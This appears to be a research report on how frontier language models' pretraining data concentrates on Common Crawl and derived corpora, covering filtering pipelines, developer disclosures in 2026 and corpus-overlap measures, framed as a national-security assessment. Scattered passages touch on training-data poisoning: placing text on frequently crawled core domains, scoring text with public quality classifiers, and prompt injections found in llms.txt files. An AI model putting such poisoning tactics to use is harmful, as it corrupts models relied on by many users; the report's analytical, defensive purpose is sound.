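# Concentration of frontier AI training data on a few web sources, and what it means for national security

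## Web crawls, shared snapshots and scraping companies

A large language model learns to produce text by predicting it, and its training requires trillions of words. The public web is the largest source of this text. An AI company can fetch pages with its own crawler (a program that downloads web pages automatically), take them from a free public archive, or buy them from a firm that collects and sells web data. The national security question is whether a single fault or hostile act could affect all the leading US models if they learned from the same pages.

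Frontier developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Most of them do not disclose their training data, so the common belief that they all depend on a single archive remains unconfirmed. How web pages are turned into training data is much better known, because a few open projects have published their methods, filters and the resulting text.

### From a web page to a model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer cuts text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and feeds them to the model in order. At every position the model gives a probability to each possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Formally, training minimises the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the corpus, where xₜ is the token at position t. This sum doesn't depend on whether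 a passage is true. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a study for Mozilla, points out that the corpus is too large for people to write, label or review, so developers rely on automated curation. Post-training later shapes how the model follows instructions and answers questions.

*Olmo 3* (2025) gives a very full public account of how a web page can become training data. In it, the Allen Institute for AI, a US nonprofit, documents a model and its training corpus, Dolma 3. The institute began with 104 snapshots from Common Crawl, the nonprofit behind the best-known public archive of crawled pages. A snapshot is a dated, fixed collection of pages from one crawl. Together, the 104 snapshots held 252.6 billion documents.

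A page can enter a snapshot only if its address is in Common Crawl's database and is selected for that month's list. The crawler reads the site's robots.txt file, in which the owner states which crawlers may fetch which pages, and requests the page if the file allows it. It keeps at most 5 MiB of the response. Until March 2025 the limit was 1 MiB, according to Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, the release note for its latest snapshot. The crawler saves the response, including its HTML code, in a WARC file, the standard format for web archives. Common Crawl also publishes smaller companion files, with metadata and links in WAT files and plain text in WET files.

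The next step is text extraction, which strips out code, menus and advertisements. The WET files would save builders this work, but they keep a lot of menu text, and most recent builders start from the raw HTML instead. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained models with the same recipe on text from different extractors. Models trained on text from either of two dedicated tools scored at least 2.5 points higher on a set of 22 benchmark tasks than models trained on the WET files.

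The Olmo 3 team then removed pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, pages of extreme length, pages full of symbols or repeated phrases, and every page that a small classifier did not recognise as English. The last filter would remove a Spanish version of the well-water page. Together, the filters removed 84.6% of the documents and left 38.8 billion.

The Olmo 3 team then deleted exact copies, which made up 67% of the remaining documents, partly because the same page turns up in crawl after crawl. That left 12.8 billion documents. A second pass looked for near-copies, such as the same notice on two county sites with different headers, and kept the most recently crawled version. The usual method is MinHash, which reduces each document to a short list of numerical fingerprints and compares the lists. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes a version used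 for another corpus, in which each document gets 112 fingerprints in 14 groups of eight, and two documents count as duplicates if all eight match in any one group. If s is the similarity of the two documents (the five-word sequences they share, divided by all the sequences in either), the chance of a match is 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴. That is about 5% at s = 0.5, 77% at 0.75 and over 99% at 0.9, so lightly edited copies are rarely kept as separate documents, but thorough rewrites usually are. After this pass and another that cut repeated passages, the team had 9.7 billion documents.

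In the last step, the team set how often each page appears in the training data. They sorted the pages into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 tiers by a quality score. The score comes from a classifier trained to distinguish chat and question-and-answer text from ordinary web pages, so "quality" here means roughly how much a page resembles a helpful answer. The team used small trial models to help set each topic's share. Within a topic, they repeated the highest-scoring pages up to seven times and left out the lowest-scoring ones, which were the bottom 40% in the example they give.

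The final mix contained 3.15 billion web documents, about one for every eighty initial captures. Common Crawl pages supplied 76.1% of the mix's 5.93 trillion tokens, or nearly 79% including the mathematical pages another group had already selected from the same archive. Most of the rest came from academic papers and code.

### Three routes to a developer

The well-water page could also have reached a developer without Common Crawl. Penedo and colleagues say that OpenAI and Anthropic scrape the web themselves, and that doing so at scale takes significant resources and expertise. The Allen Institute used its own crawler to gather 238 million academic PDFs for Olmo 3. The crawler obeyed robots.txt and did not bypass paywalls. A developer with its own crawler chooses what to visit and when, and a fault in that crawler affects only that company.

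A public snapshot is free to download, and everyone who downloads it gets the same files, with the same gaps and the same planted text, if any.

The remaining route is a scraping provider, a company that sells web data or the means of collecting it from sites that block ordinary crawlers, sometimes through household internet connections. Blocking creates this market. *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (Macpherson and Tumadóttir, 2026) describes technology firms that sometimes ignore site owners' access signals, get around rate limits or mask their origins, and publishers that respond with blocking, licences and lawsuits. Macpherson and Tumadóttir write as advocates for an open web, and their charge is general, but it fits the incentives, because a developer gains more from a supplier that can still get in as more sites shut out known crawlers. Such sales are usually private,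 so two developers could share a provider without knowing it.

A developer can combine all three, and can also license text directly from a publisher. The evidence on which frontier developers use which methods is patchy.

### Common Crawl and what it leaves out

Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl in California in 2007, after several years at Google, which had bought an earlier company of his. He wanted researchers and small firms to have the kind of crawl data that only large search companies could afford to gather. According to Common Crawl, collection began in 2008 and Amazon has hosted the archive for free since 2012. In 2013 the organisation replaced its original crawler with one based on Apache Nutch, an open-source program. For some years it relied on outside donors, mainly the search start-up blekko, for lists of addresses to visit. Since 2017 it has found and ranked addresses mostly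 by its own methods and has published a new snapshot roughly every month. Baack counted three employees in 2023, and there are now about 18. Most of the organisation's money comes from the Elbaz family's foundation.

The November 2026 snapshot was crawled from the 6th to the 19th. It holds 2.20 billion pages, or 382 TiB uncompressed, from 34.2 million registered domains, an average of about 64 pages per domain. Common Crawl advertises three to five billion new pages a month on its home page. That figure looks out of date, because only 767.9 million of the addresses in the November snapshot, about a third, were new to the archive.

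Common Crawl's main crawl engineer told Baack that the archive is very small relative to the number of web addresses known to exist, and that the common claim that it is a copy of the web is "absolutely not true". *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introduction for researchers, makes a similar claim about pretraining corpora, calling them "essentially the whole web or at least a massive portion of it".

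The archive is a sample by design. The crawler draws on a database that held about 25 billion addresses in August 2023 and fetches only a fixed number of them per crawl. It chooses them largely by harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily one can reach a domain by following links. For a domain x, this is the sum of 1/d(y, x) over all other domains y, where d(y, x) is the number of links on the shortest path from y to x. The crawler includes domains with high scores and takes more pages from those that score higher. It adds points for addresses it has not visited lately. It never takes a whole site, and the archive contains no complete copy of Wikipedia. The limit on crawl size is partly meant to maintain quality, since the director expected a crawl ten times the size to bring in more junk.

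Other gaps are unrelated to ranking. Large sites, including Facebook and *The New York Times*, use robots.txt to exclude the crawler. The crawler also runs from the United States, so a multilingual site may serve it the English pages.

The set of domains in Common Crawl's snapshots is fairly stable from month to month. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), all at Common Crawl, compared 51 crawls from 2020 to 2025 in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*. They modelled the eligible domains as a pool from which each crawl draws a fraction c, while a fraction α survives from one crawl to the next. To predict the share of one crawl's domains that reappears Δt crawls later, they fitted κ + (1 − κ)·c·α^Δt, where κ is the share of eligible domains in a permanent core, and c and α describe only the domains outside it. A simpler model that treats all domains alike, c·α^Δt, did not fit the data. They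 estimated κ at about 0.4, meaning that about 40% of eligible domains behave as if the crawler visits them every time, while the others come and go. This figure covers only the domains that Common Crawl's ranking rules keep in the pool, not the whole web, whose size is unknown. Someone who wants text to appear in snapshot after snapshot would do better to place it on a core domain.

### The family of derived corpora

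Developers train on derived corpora, which someone has extracted, filtered and deduplicated from one or more snapshots, rather than on the raw snapshots. Many use a corpus that another organisation made. The best-known English corpora are related to one another.

| Corpus | Maker | Year | Size in tokens | What it takes from the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Google | 2019 | 160 billion (another count gives about 360 billion) | Nothing; built from a single snapshot |
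| RefinedWeb | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | 2023 | 5 trillion, of which 600 billion public | Nothing directly; reuses page rules from DeepMind's private MassiveText |
| FineWeb | Hugging Face | 2024 | 15 trillion at release | Part of RefinedWeb's filter set-up, rules from C4 |
| DCLM | A group of universities and companies | 2024 | 240 trillion in the raw pool, 3.8 trillion in the filtered baseline | RefinedWeb's filter rules |
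| Nemotron-CC | NVIDIA | 2024 | 6.3 trillion, of which 1.9 trillion machine-written | DCLM's quality classifier, FineWeb's scoring method |
| Dolma 3 | Allen Institute for AI | 2025 | 9.3 trillion in the pool, 5.9 trillion in the training mix | DCLM's extracted text and most of its filter recipe |

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced C4, gives its size only as "hundreds of gigabytes" of text. The lower token count comes from Li and colleagues, and the higher from *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023). *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) reports that FineWeb has kept growing and now exceeds 18.5 trillion tokens.

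Repetition within the datasets matters more than any of this. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) estimated that removing near-duplicates across all of DCLM would shrink it from 3.8 trillion tokens to about 1.0 trillion, compared with 4.4 trillion for the human-written part of their own dataset. Some builders leave repeats in on purpose. When the FineWeb team deduplicated across all 96 of its snapshots, the models hardly improved, and in an old snapshot the 10% of text that remained was worse than the 90% removed. Deduplicating each snapshot separately worked better, but it means that a page that stays online for years can appear in FineWeb many times.

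The last column is the one relevant to security. The Allen Institute imitated DCLM and, where it could, reused text that the DCLM group had already extracted. Its previous model, Olmo 2, was trained on the DCLM baseline itself, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains, and a later training stage of Olmo 3 includes five billion tokens of machine-written questions and answers from NVIDIA's corpus. An error in one dataset can therefore carry over into later datasets and the models trained on them. Corpora in other languages also draw on Common Crawl. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) describes it as the upstream source for many web corpora, including the Chinese part of the multilingual corpus OSCAR. The European corpus HPLT is a partial exception, since it also draws on the Internet Archive.

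### Where supply can concentrate

"Concentration" can mean three different things here, and each one exposes the models to a different kind of fault.

A few heavily linked websites may supply a large part of every developer's training corpus, and text planted on them can reach a developer by any route, including its own crawler. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* examined 584,107 files that websites provide for AI systems to read and found that a few contained prompt injections, which are instructions meant to hijack a model. Prompt injections normally target a model that reads the page while doing a task, so these files are poor evidence of attempts to tamper with training data, but they do show that the crawl archive contains hostile text.

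Datasets can also depend on the same crawl or the same supplier. The old 1 MiB limit is a harmless example. All six corpora in the table, as first released, use snapshots from before March 2025, so very long pages were cut off at the same length in all of them. A developer that relied only on its own crawler would avoid that flaw, though its data may well have others.

The filters are easier to overlook, but two developers with separate crawls could still favour the same kind of page if they ran the same public classifier over them. NVIDIA used DCLM's classifier as one of three, and the Allen Institute trained its own largely on the same examples. Because DCLM's classifier is public, anyone can also use it to score a text before posting it. Filters cannot recover a page that the crawler never fetched, as Paris and colleagues point out.

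An assessment has to establish how much of the leading US models' training text passes through the same websites, suppliers and filters, and whether models that share this text fail in the same ways. It then has to judge how a hostile state, a failed supplier or a court ruling could affect the models through those shared points, and which remedies are worth their cost.

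## Finding out which developers use which sources

When people say that the leading AI models all train on Common Crawl, they can mean that each developer trained on some Common Crawl text, that this text made up a large share of the training data, or that the developers depend on it because they would struggle to replace it. Each claim needs different evidence. Nearly all the public evidence is about whether developers used Common Crawl at all. Figures for its share of the training data exist mostly for old models and open ones, and an analyst has to infer dependence from what other sources a developer could use.

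### Grading the evidence

One workable method is to state the claim that a named model was trained on a particular source, find the best evidence for it, and grade that evidence by how directly its author knows the facts and what the author risks by misstating them. Grades run from 1 (strongest) to 6 (weakest).

1. A technical paper by the developer. Its authors built the dataset, and a good paper gives amounts as well as names, as *Olmo 3* does. It covers one model, and the company decides what to leave out. System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, belong here too, but they seldom help. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, gives the typical wording as a "proprietary mix" of public, licensed and in-house data.

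2. A formal disclosure, above all one that a law requires. A false answer can bring a penalty, so a developer that names a source here very probably used it. The forms ask for little about amounts, though, and Maynard points out that nobody audits the answers.

3. A court record. A judge can make a company produce documents and testimony, which no outside researcher can do. Sworn evidence about a current model would outrank everything else on this list, but much of what companies hand over stays sealed, and cases tend to concern older models. The wording also needs care. When Anthropic settled a case over pirated books, it said that the specific digital copies the agreement covered had not gone into its commercial models, according to a *Washington Post* story that the software developer Willison quotes. That leaves open whether Anthropic trained on other copies of the same books. A complaint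 is weaker still, since it contains only one side's allegations.

4. A crawler's name in a server log. A program that fetches a page normally gives a name, such as GPTBot or ClaudeBot, and the website's server records it. Anyone can fake the name, so the analyst has to check it against the internet addresses that the developer publishes. A genuine entry shows that the company fetched the page but not that it trained on it. Googlebot, for example, gathers pages for Google's search engine as well. Google-Extended, the robots.txt setting with which a site can refuse AI training, is not a separate crawler and never shows up in a log. A developer that buys pages from a scraping provider leaves no trace at all.

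5. A supplier's own claim. A scraping company gains by appearing to serve famous customers, and confidentiality terms, which Microsoft's *MAI Image 2.5 Data Card* gives as the reason for not naming some data suppliers, stop the customers from confirming or correcting it. Bright Data's statements about its AI customers belong in this grade.

6. Inference from a model's output. If a model recites a long and unusual passage word for word, it almost certainly trained on a copy. The copy could have come from Common Crawl, the developer's own crawler, a purchased dataset or another site that quoted it, so output rarely identifies the route. A model's answer to a direct question about its training data is worth very little, because the model has no record to consult.

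It also helps to check who wrote a sentence. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* is part of an index that scores AI companies on openness. The line "We acquire publicly available data from only two sources: The Pile and CommonCrawl" appears directly under Google's answer about public datasets, but it is the index's sample of a good answer, not Google's statement. The same line appears in Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*. Google declined to name any dataset, and xAI provided no information on the subject.

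### GPT-3 and the Mozilla count

Much of what people believe about Common Crawl comes from GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020 and later adapted to make ChatGPT. People quote two different figures for Common Crawl's share of GPT-3's training data. Mozilla (2024), announcing Baack's study, said that over 80% of GPT-3's tokens came from Common Crawl. OpenAI's paper on the model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), gives Common Crawl's share of the training mix as 60%.

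The 82% and 60% figures for Common Crawl's share of GPT-3's training data are both correct. The first is its share of the tokens OpenAI assembled, and the second is its share of the tokens used in training. OpenAI assembled about 499 billion tokens: 410 billion from filtered Common Crawl pages, 19 billion from pages that Reddit users had linked to, 67 billion from two collections of books and 3 billion from Wikipedia. It then gave each dataset a sampling weight, the probability that the next piece of training text comes from that dataset, and set Common Crawl's at 60%. Training ran for 300 billion tokens, so about 180 billion came from Common Crawl, or 44% of the Common Crawl tokens OpenAI had. OpenAI used the Wikipedia text about three times.

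The 60% figure is the one to use for influence on the model, since it describes the text that GPT-3 actually learned from. The difference matters for security too. If OpenAI sampled evenly, a page planted in the Common Crawl portion had less than an even chance of entering training at all, while a sentence planted in Wikipedia would have come up about three times. (The Reddit-linked pages had a weight of 22%. Together with Common Crawl that makes 82% again, by coincidence, and this time the figure does describe the training mix: it is the share of ordinary web pages.)

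Baack then looked at how common the practice was among 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023, taken mainly from two academic surveys of the field. For each model, Baack read the developer's paper and recorded whether the developer had used Common Crawl and, if so, which filtered version. At least 64% of the models, or about 30 of the 47, used Common Crawl.

The count is "at least" because some information was missing. OpenAI had published nothing about GPT-4's training data, and Meta had published nothing about Llama 2's. Baack mentions both gaps. The count also gives every model equal weight, regardless of how many users it had. It is good evidence that Common Crawl was the standard source for developers who published their methods up to 2023. It is weakest as evidence about the companies that matter most here, which have since built larger data operations.

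### What two laws have brought out

Since January 2026, a California law, AB 2013, has required developers to publish documentation on the data used to train any generative AI system they offer to Californians. The documentation must include a "high-level summary of the datasets" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 3111*). The law firm Goodwin (2026) counted 12 categories of required information and expected other developers to model their statements on those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

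The "high-level" summaries have turned out to be very general. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* takes up less than a page and lists public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, meaning text or images that AI models generate. It puts the total at trillions of tokens and names no dataset. Meta answers the law's questions one by one on its transparency site but doesn't name any datasets either. Anthropic's document has more structure, according to Goodwin. Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* argues, from the result of a detection program, that a language model wrote all of it. If so, that would be a reason not to read much into the exact wording, though the contents could still be true.

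xAI went to court to block the law. As Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains, the company argues that the statute takes its trade secrets and compels it to speak, in breach of the Fifth and First Amendments. The court refused a preliminary injunction, according to AI-Radar's *California vs. xAI*, so the duty stands for now.

Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content on a common form. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that the duty began on 2 August 2025, enforcement began a year later, and models already on the market have until August 2027. Its search up to 12 January 2026 found five summaries, none from a major provider. Enforcement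 led providers to publish more. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where two of the three researchers work, had found 39 by early August. Its running tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80, along with 46 models that seem to need a summary and have none.

The summary form requires a developer to name every "large" public dataset. The Spanish government's open data portal, datos.gob.es (2025), defines a large dataset as one that supplies more than 3% of the public data used for a given type of content, such as text. If a developer names Common Crawl, the archive probably passed that threshold, but it could still be a very small share of the model's text. If public datasets made up a tenth of the text, 3% of them would be 0.3% of the total.

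Under the rule, a developer that uses public datasets could truthfully leave the list empty only if none of them exceeded 3%, which would require at least 34 datasets. An incomplete answer is more likely, so an empty list is not evidence that a developer avoids Common Crawl.

Two other questions on the form could have been more useful to a security analyst. One asks for the top 10% of scraped domains by amount of data, according to the business news site PYMNTS. The answers would show whether the developers' crawls rely on the same websites. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that no provider had listed any specific sites, and that most named Common Crawl without giving the version, so outsiders can't check which pages were included. The other question covers private datasets from third parties, including data intermediaries,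 but asks for names only "if publicly known". A developer can therefore fill in the form correctly without revealing that it buys from a scraping company, or which one.

### The position in 2026

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers that model and all later releases in its lifecycle, names only one public dataset, Common Crawl. OpenAI also reports using its own crawler, GPTBot. It says it tries to apply sites' robots.txt rules for GPTBot to the public web datasets as well, so a site that blocks GPTBot may also be missing from OpenAI's copy of Common Crawl.

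OpenAI dates its crawled data from "approximately March 2013", nearly three years before the company existed, and says in its California statement that it began collecting data in about 2018. The oldest pages must therefore have come from another collector. Common Crawl is an obvious candidate because its archive goes back that far, but a commercial supplier with old crawls would fit the dates equally well.

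Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) also lists several public repositories, "notably including Common Crawl", and specialised datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face. *Claude Opus 5* (2026), an evaluation by AI Accountability Lab, found no other dataset described. Hugging Face hosts FineWeb and other corpora derived from Common Crawl, so Anthropic could be getting Common Crawl text there as well, already filtered by someone else. Anthropic's own crawler, ClaudeBot, supplied pages from March 2024 to July 2026. The company also used licensed data, private datasets from third parties, chats from users who allow it, and "acquired physical texts", which presumably means scanned books.

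Microsoft is the only one of the seven with grade 1 evidence, and that evidence contradicts the company's marketing. When Microsoft launched MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model, in June 2026, it promised clean, commercially licensed data, but the model's technical paper also describes a web corpus. Willison (2026) quotes Microsoft's statement that most of its web pages came from a proprietary crawl, and The Decoder's *Microsoft trained its MAI models on unlicensed web data* reports that Common Crawl was among the other sources.

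Two page counts from that paper can't be used to calculate Common Crawl's share of Microsoft's data. The trade publication ComplexDiscovery puts Microsoft's own crawl at about 1.2 trillion pages before filtering. Live in the Future's *Microsoft Told Enterprise Buyers Its New AI Was Trained on ‘Clean Data.’* reports 24.2 billion pages from Common Crawl after deduplication. The second figure is 2% of the first, but the first counts raw pages and the second counts what remained after Microsoft removed the copies. The 24.2 billion is better compared with Olmo 3's 12.8 billion documents after exact deduplication. Microsoft's figure is nearly twice that, which suggests that Microsoft used much of Common Crawl's archive and not just a few recent snapshots.

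According to the blogger finisky, in *MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft used no open-source training datasets and excluded Hugging Face and its mirrors from the data. If so, Microsoft trains on Common Crawl's pages, as other developers do, but not on the text of FineWeb or similar datasets.

Google, Meta and xAI all report using public datasets but name none. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, lists only sectors (education, government, law and research) instead of dataset names. C4 shows that Google has used Common Crawl, but for a model several generations older. In its index, Stanford CRFM records Google's explanation that detailed reporting of training data can create security vulnerabilities and help people poison the data.

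That argument has some force, because an attacker who knew the exact sites, dates and filters could place text much more efficiently. It is a weaker reason to withhold the name of Common Crawl, since any attacker would try Common Crawl anyway and OpenAI and Anthropic publish the name. Secrecy also harms security, because a government can't tell whether several developers share a weak point if none of them will say what they use.

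Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for a model called Muse Spark, answers the question about large public datasets with "a mix of publicly available, licensed data" and information from Meta's own products, including public posts on Instagram and Facebook. Meta confirms that it runs crawlers and refers readers to its developer site for their names. xAI is now legally SpaceXAI, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) lists an "xAI Web Crawler", posts from the social network X, and licensed and private datasets. Posts on their own platforms give both companies a large source of text that competitors can't freely copy.

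The evidence is thinnest for Amazon. Its cloud division, AWS, lists licensed, proprietary, synthetic and open-source datasets as its sources, along with public content "including web crawled data". Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* adds a licence from *The New York Times* that covers model training. AI Accountability Lab's *Nova 2 Lite* (2026) reports that Amazon last updated its published EU summary for the Nova 2 Lite model in July 2026. Amazon also hosts Common Crawl's archive, so it has easy access to the data, but this doesn't show that it trains on it.

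The grade in the table applies to the best evidence for what a developer does report. "Not established" means this evidence doesn't settle the matter either way.

| Developer | Common Crawl | Own crawler | Licensed or purchased data | Best evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes, for most of its web pages | Yes | Technical paper on MAI-Thinking-1, as reported by Willison and The Decoder | 1 |
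| OpenAI | Yes | GPTBot | Partner data and private datasets | EU summary for GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 2 |
| Anthropic | Yes | ClaudeBot | Yes | EU summary for Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 2 |
| Google | Not established | Several, including Googlebot | Private datasets | EU summary for Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 2 |
| Meta | Not established | Yes, names on its developer site | Yes | EU summary for Muse Spark (Meta) | 2 |
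| xAI | Not established | "xAI Web Crawler" | Yes | EU summary for Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 2 |
| Amazon | Not established | Uses crawled text; crawler not established | Yes | Company disclosure (AWS) | 2 |

Microsoft's data card for its image model MAI Image 2.5 shows that the company used Bingbot, its search crawler, for the model. Few websites are willing to block Bingbot or Googlebot, because they would disappear from search results. Google and Microsoft may therefore reach pages that GPTBot and ClaudeBot can't, and so be less likely than other developers to need an outside supplier.

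### Do the figures for open models carry over?

Common Crawl supplied more than three-quarters of the training text for Olmo 3. The share may be different for closed models, mainly because frontier developers now crawl the web themselves, license text, generate their own, and do far more training after pretraining than OpenAI did for GPT-3.

The objection about crawling is largely right. Microsoft's paper is the only one from the seven companies that puts a meaningful limit on Common Crawl's share of the training data. If most of Microsoft's web pages came from its own crawl, Common Crawl supplied less than half of them, and a smaller share of the whole corpus, which also includes PDFs, code, books, journals and purchased datasets. That is well below the figure for Olmo 3. A company in this position could continue without access to new Common Crawl snapshots.

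A developer that adds its own crawl to Common Crawl depends less on the archive, but text planted in the archive can still reach it. A new crawl also can't collect pages that disappeared before it began. Anthropic reports that crawling for Claude Opus 5 began in March 2024, and SpaceXAI gives January 2024 for Grok 4.5. Pages that disappeared before then are available only from someone who saved them, which may be one reason why companies with large crawlers of their own still use a free archive.

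Licensed data probably supplements web text more than it replaces it. OpenAI says its partnerships may bring in non-public material such as archives and metadata, and that it doesn't enter them solely to get public data. None of the companies gives an amount.

Synthetic text is harder to assess. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all report using it, again without giving amounts. The practice isn't universal in pretraining: finisky reports that Microsoft used no model-generated text among its 30 trillion pretraining tokens and tried to detect and remove any that its crawler had picked up. Synthetic text also can't be assumed to be independent of the web. OpenAI generated some of GPT-6 Astra's training data with GPT-5.5, and it lists Common Crawl among GPT-5.5's sources. OpenAI also used third-party models, so a flaw in another company's data could in principle reach GPT-6 Astra through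 text that never appeared on the web. Experiments would be needed to measure how much of a flaw survives this process.

Later training doesn't replace the original corpus either. xAI made Grok 4.6 by training Grok 4.5 further, partly on anonymised records of people working in the coding tool Cursor, so the new model still contains whatever Grok 4.5 had learned from the web. Google says that every later model in the Gemini 3 Pro family, up to Gemini 3.5 Flash, builds on Gemini 3 Pro, which has a knowledge cut-off of January 2025. So a fault in a pretraining corpus can persist through a series of releases. The data disclosures don't show whether post-training suppresses its effects.

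None of the seven companies has published the web's present share of its training data. xAI comes closest, stating that publicly available internet content was the "primary source" for Grok 4.5. The size figures in the EU form don't help, because the top band covers anything over 10 trillion tokens. Maynard notes that SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters, falls in the same band as Google's and OpenAI's flagships. Exact figures are available only for GPT-3 and the open models, and neither resembles a frontier developer's data operation in 2026.

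The companies also do not disclose which Common Crawl snapshots they used, how often they repeated each source, which websites they crawl most, which filters they apply, or who sells them data. The filters and suppliers matter most for this assessment, because developers with separate crawlers may still use the same ones.

The evidence shows that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each trained a model released in 2026 partly on text from Common Crawl, and that each also used its own crawler. Google, Meta, xAI and Amazon use crawled web text, but their disclosures do not establish whether any of it comes from Common Crawl. No public evidence shows that any of the seven companies depends on Common Crawl, and Microsoft's paper is evidence that Microsoft does not.

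## Measuring how far the training corpora overlap

Developers that combine Common Crawl with their own crawls could hold nearly the same text or mostly different text, and their disclosures don't show which. Researchers have measured overlap only between open corpora, and their measures can give very different numbers for the same two corpora.

### Choosing a measure

In the table below, A and B are two corpora, treated as sets of documents. A ∩ B is the set of documents in both, and A ∪ B is the set in at least one. The table uses n for the number of documents, T for the number of tokens, and sᵢ for the share of a corpus's tokens that comes from source i.

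| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | n(A ∩ B) / n(A ∪ B) | How alike are the two corpora as wholes? |
| Containment of A in B | n(A ∩ B) / n(A) | What share of A's documents are also in B? |
| Token-weighted containment | T(A ∩ B) / T(A) | What share of A's text is also in B? |
| Herfindahl index, H | Σ sᵢ² | How far does one corpus depend on a few sources? |
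| Effective number of sources | 1 / H | How many equal sources would be just as concentrated? |

Suppose developers A and B each hold 10 billion documents and have 6 billion in common. Together they hold 14 billion different documents, so the Jaccard similarity is 6/14, or 0.43, while the containment is 6/10, or 0.6. Containment is usually the better measure for a security analyst, who wants to know how much of one developer's text a fault in the other's corpus could also affect. Containment depends on direction. If B grew to 100 billion documents and still shared only those 6 billion, 60% of A's documents would be in B's corpus but only 6% of B's would be in A's, and the Jaccard similarity would fall to 0.06.

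Weighting by tokens can change the measured overlap a lot. If the shared documents average 500 tokens and the rest of A averages 2,000, the shared text is 3 trillion of A's 11 trillion tokens, or 27%. If the developer then trains on the shared documents three times and on the others once, the shared text rises to 53% of the tokens used in training. This last figure is the closest of these measures to the shared text's influence on the model, but calculating it requires the sampling weights as well as the documents.

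Overlap is usually higher when counted by domain than by page, because two crawlers can visit the same site and fetch different pages. If A's documents come from 40 million domains and B has at least one page from 36 million of them, containment is 0.9 by domain but still 0.6 by page. The domain figure is the relevant one if an attacker takes over a whole website, while the page figure is better for text already planted on a particular page.

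Economists use the Herfindahl index to measure how far a few firms dominate a market, and it can also measure concentration in training data. *SwaFlow* (2026), which trains experimental language models on the Dolma 3 mix, lists six sources. Common Crawl has a weight of 76.07%, and the others have weights of 13.57%, 6.89%, 2.56%, 0.86% and 0.04%. The index is about 0.60, so the mix is as concentrated as one with 1.7 equally weighted sources. If the mathematical pages, which also come from Common Crawl, are counted as part of it, the equivalent number of sources falls to about 1.6.

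How diverse the training data appears depends on what counts as a source. *RedPajama* (2024), which recreates the training data of Meta's first LLaMA model, lists seven datasets, including Common Crawl and C4. Since C4 is itself Common Crawl text, counting datasets overstates the supply's diversity. Counting domains overstates it far more. Common Crawl's November snapshot comes from a single supplier, but it covers so many domains that its effective number of sources could in principle be in the millions.

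All of these measures need a rule for when two documents count as the same. Researchers usually include near-copies as well as exact ones, but they can't compare every pair directly, as *LSHBloom* (2024) explains. Two corpora of 10 billion documents each have 10²⁰ pairs between them, and comparing a billion pairs a second would take over 3,000 years.

MinHash avoids most of that work. It applies a random hash function to every short sequence of words or characters in a document and keeps the smallest value. The probability that two documents have the same smallest value equals the Jaccard similarity of their sequences, so the share of matches over many hash functions estimates that similarity. Grouping the values lets researchers look up likely matches without comparing every pair.

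Published overlap figures depend on the matching settings, so two studies of identical corpora could report quite different overlaps. FineWeb's 14 groups of eight hash values give a pair of documents with a similarity of 0.8 a 92% chance of matching. *Zyda-2* (Tokpanov, Glorioso and colleagues, 2024) used eight groups of 16, which gives the same pair a 20% chance. It also compared sequences of 25 characters, and a small edit changes more of these than it would of shorter sequences.

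### What researchers have found in open corpora

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3 and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb. Its share of Dolma 3 is lower when measured in tokens. According to *Olmo 3*, Common Crawl accounts for 9.67 billion documents and 8.14 trillion tokens in the pool, about 88% of all tokens, and for 76% of the final training mix. The gap is mainly due to academic PDFs, which average about 9,600 tokens each, compared with about 840 for a web page. They make up only 1% of the documents but nearly 14% of the mix.

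Olmo 2's training data was more concentrated. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), DCLM's filtered baseline supplied 3.71 trillion of the 3.90 trillion tokens in Olmo 2's main pretraining mix, or 95%. A fault throughout that derived corpus would have affected nearly all of the model's pretraining data.

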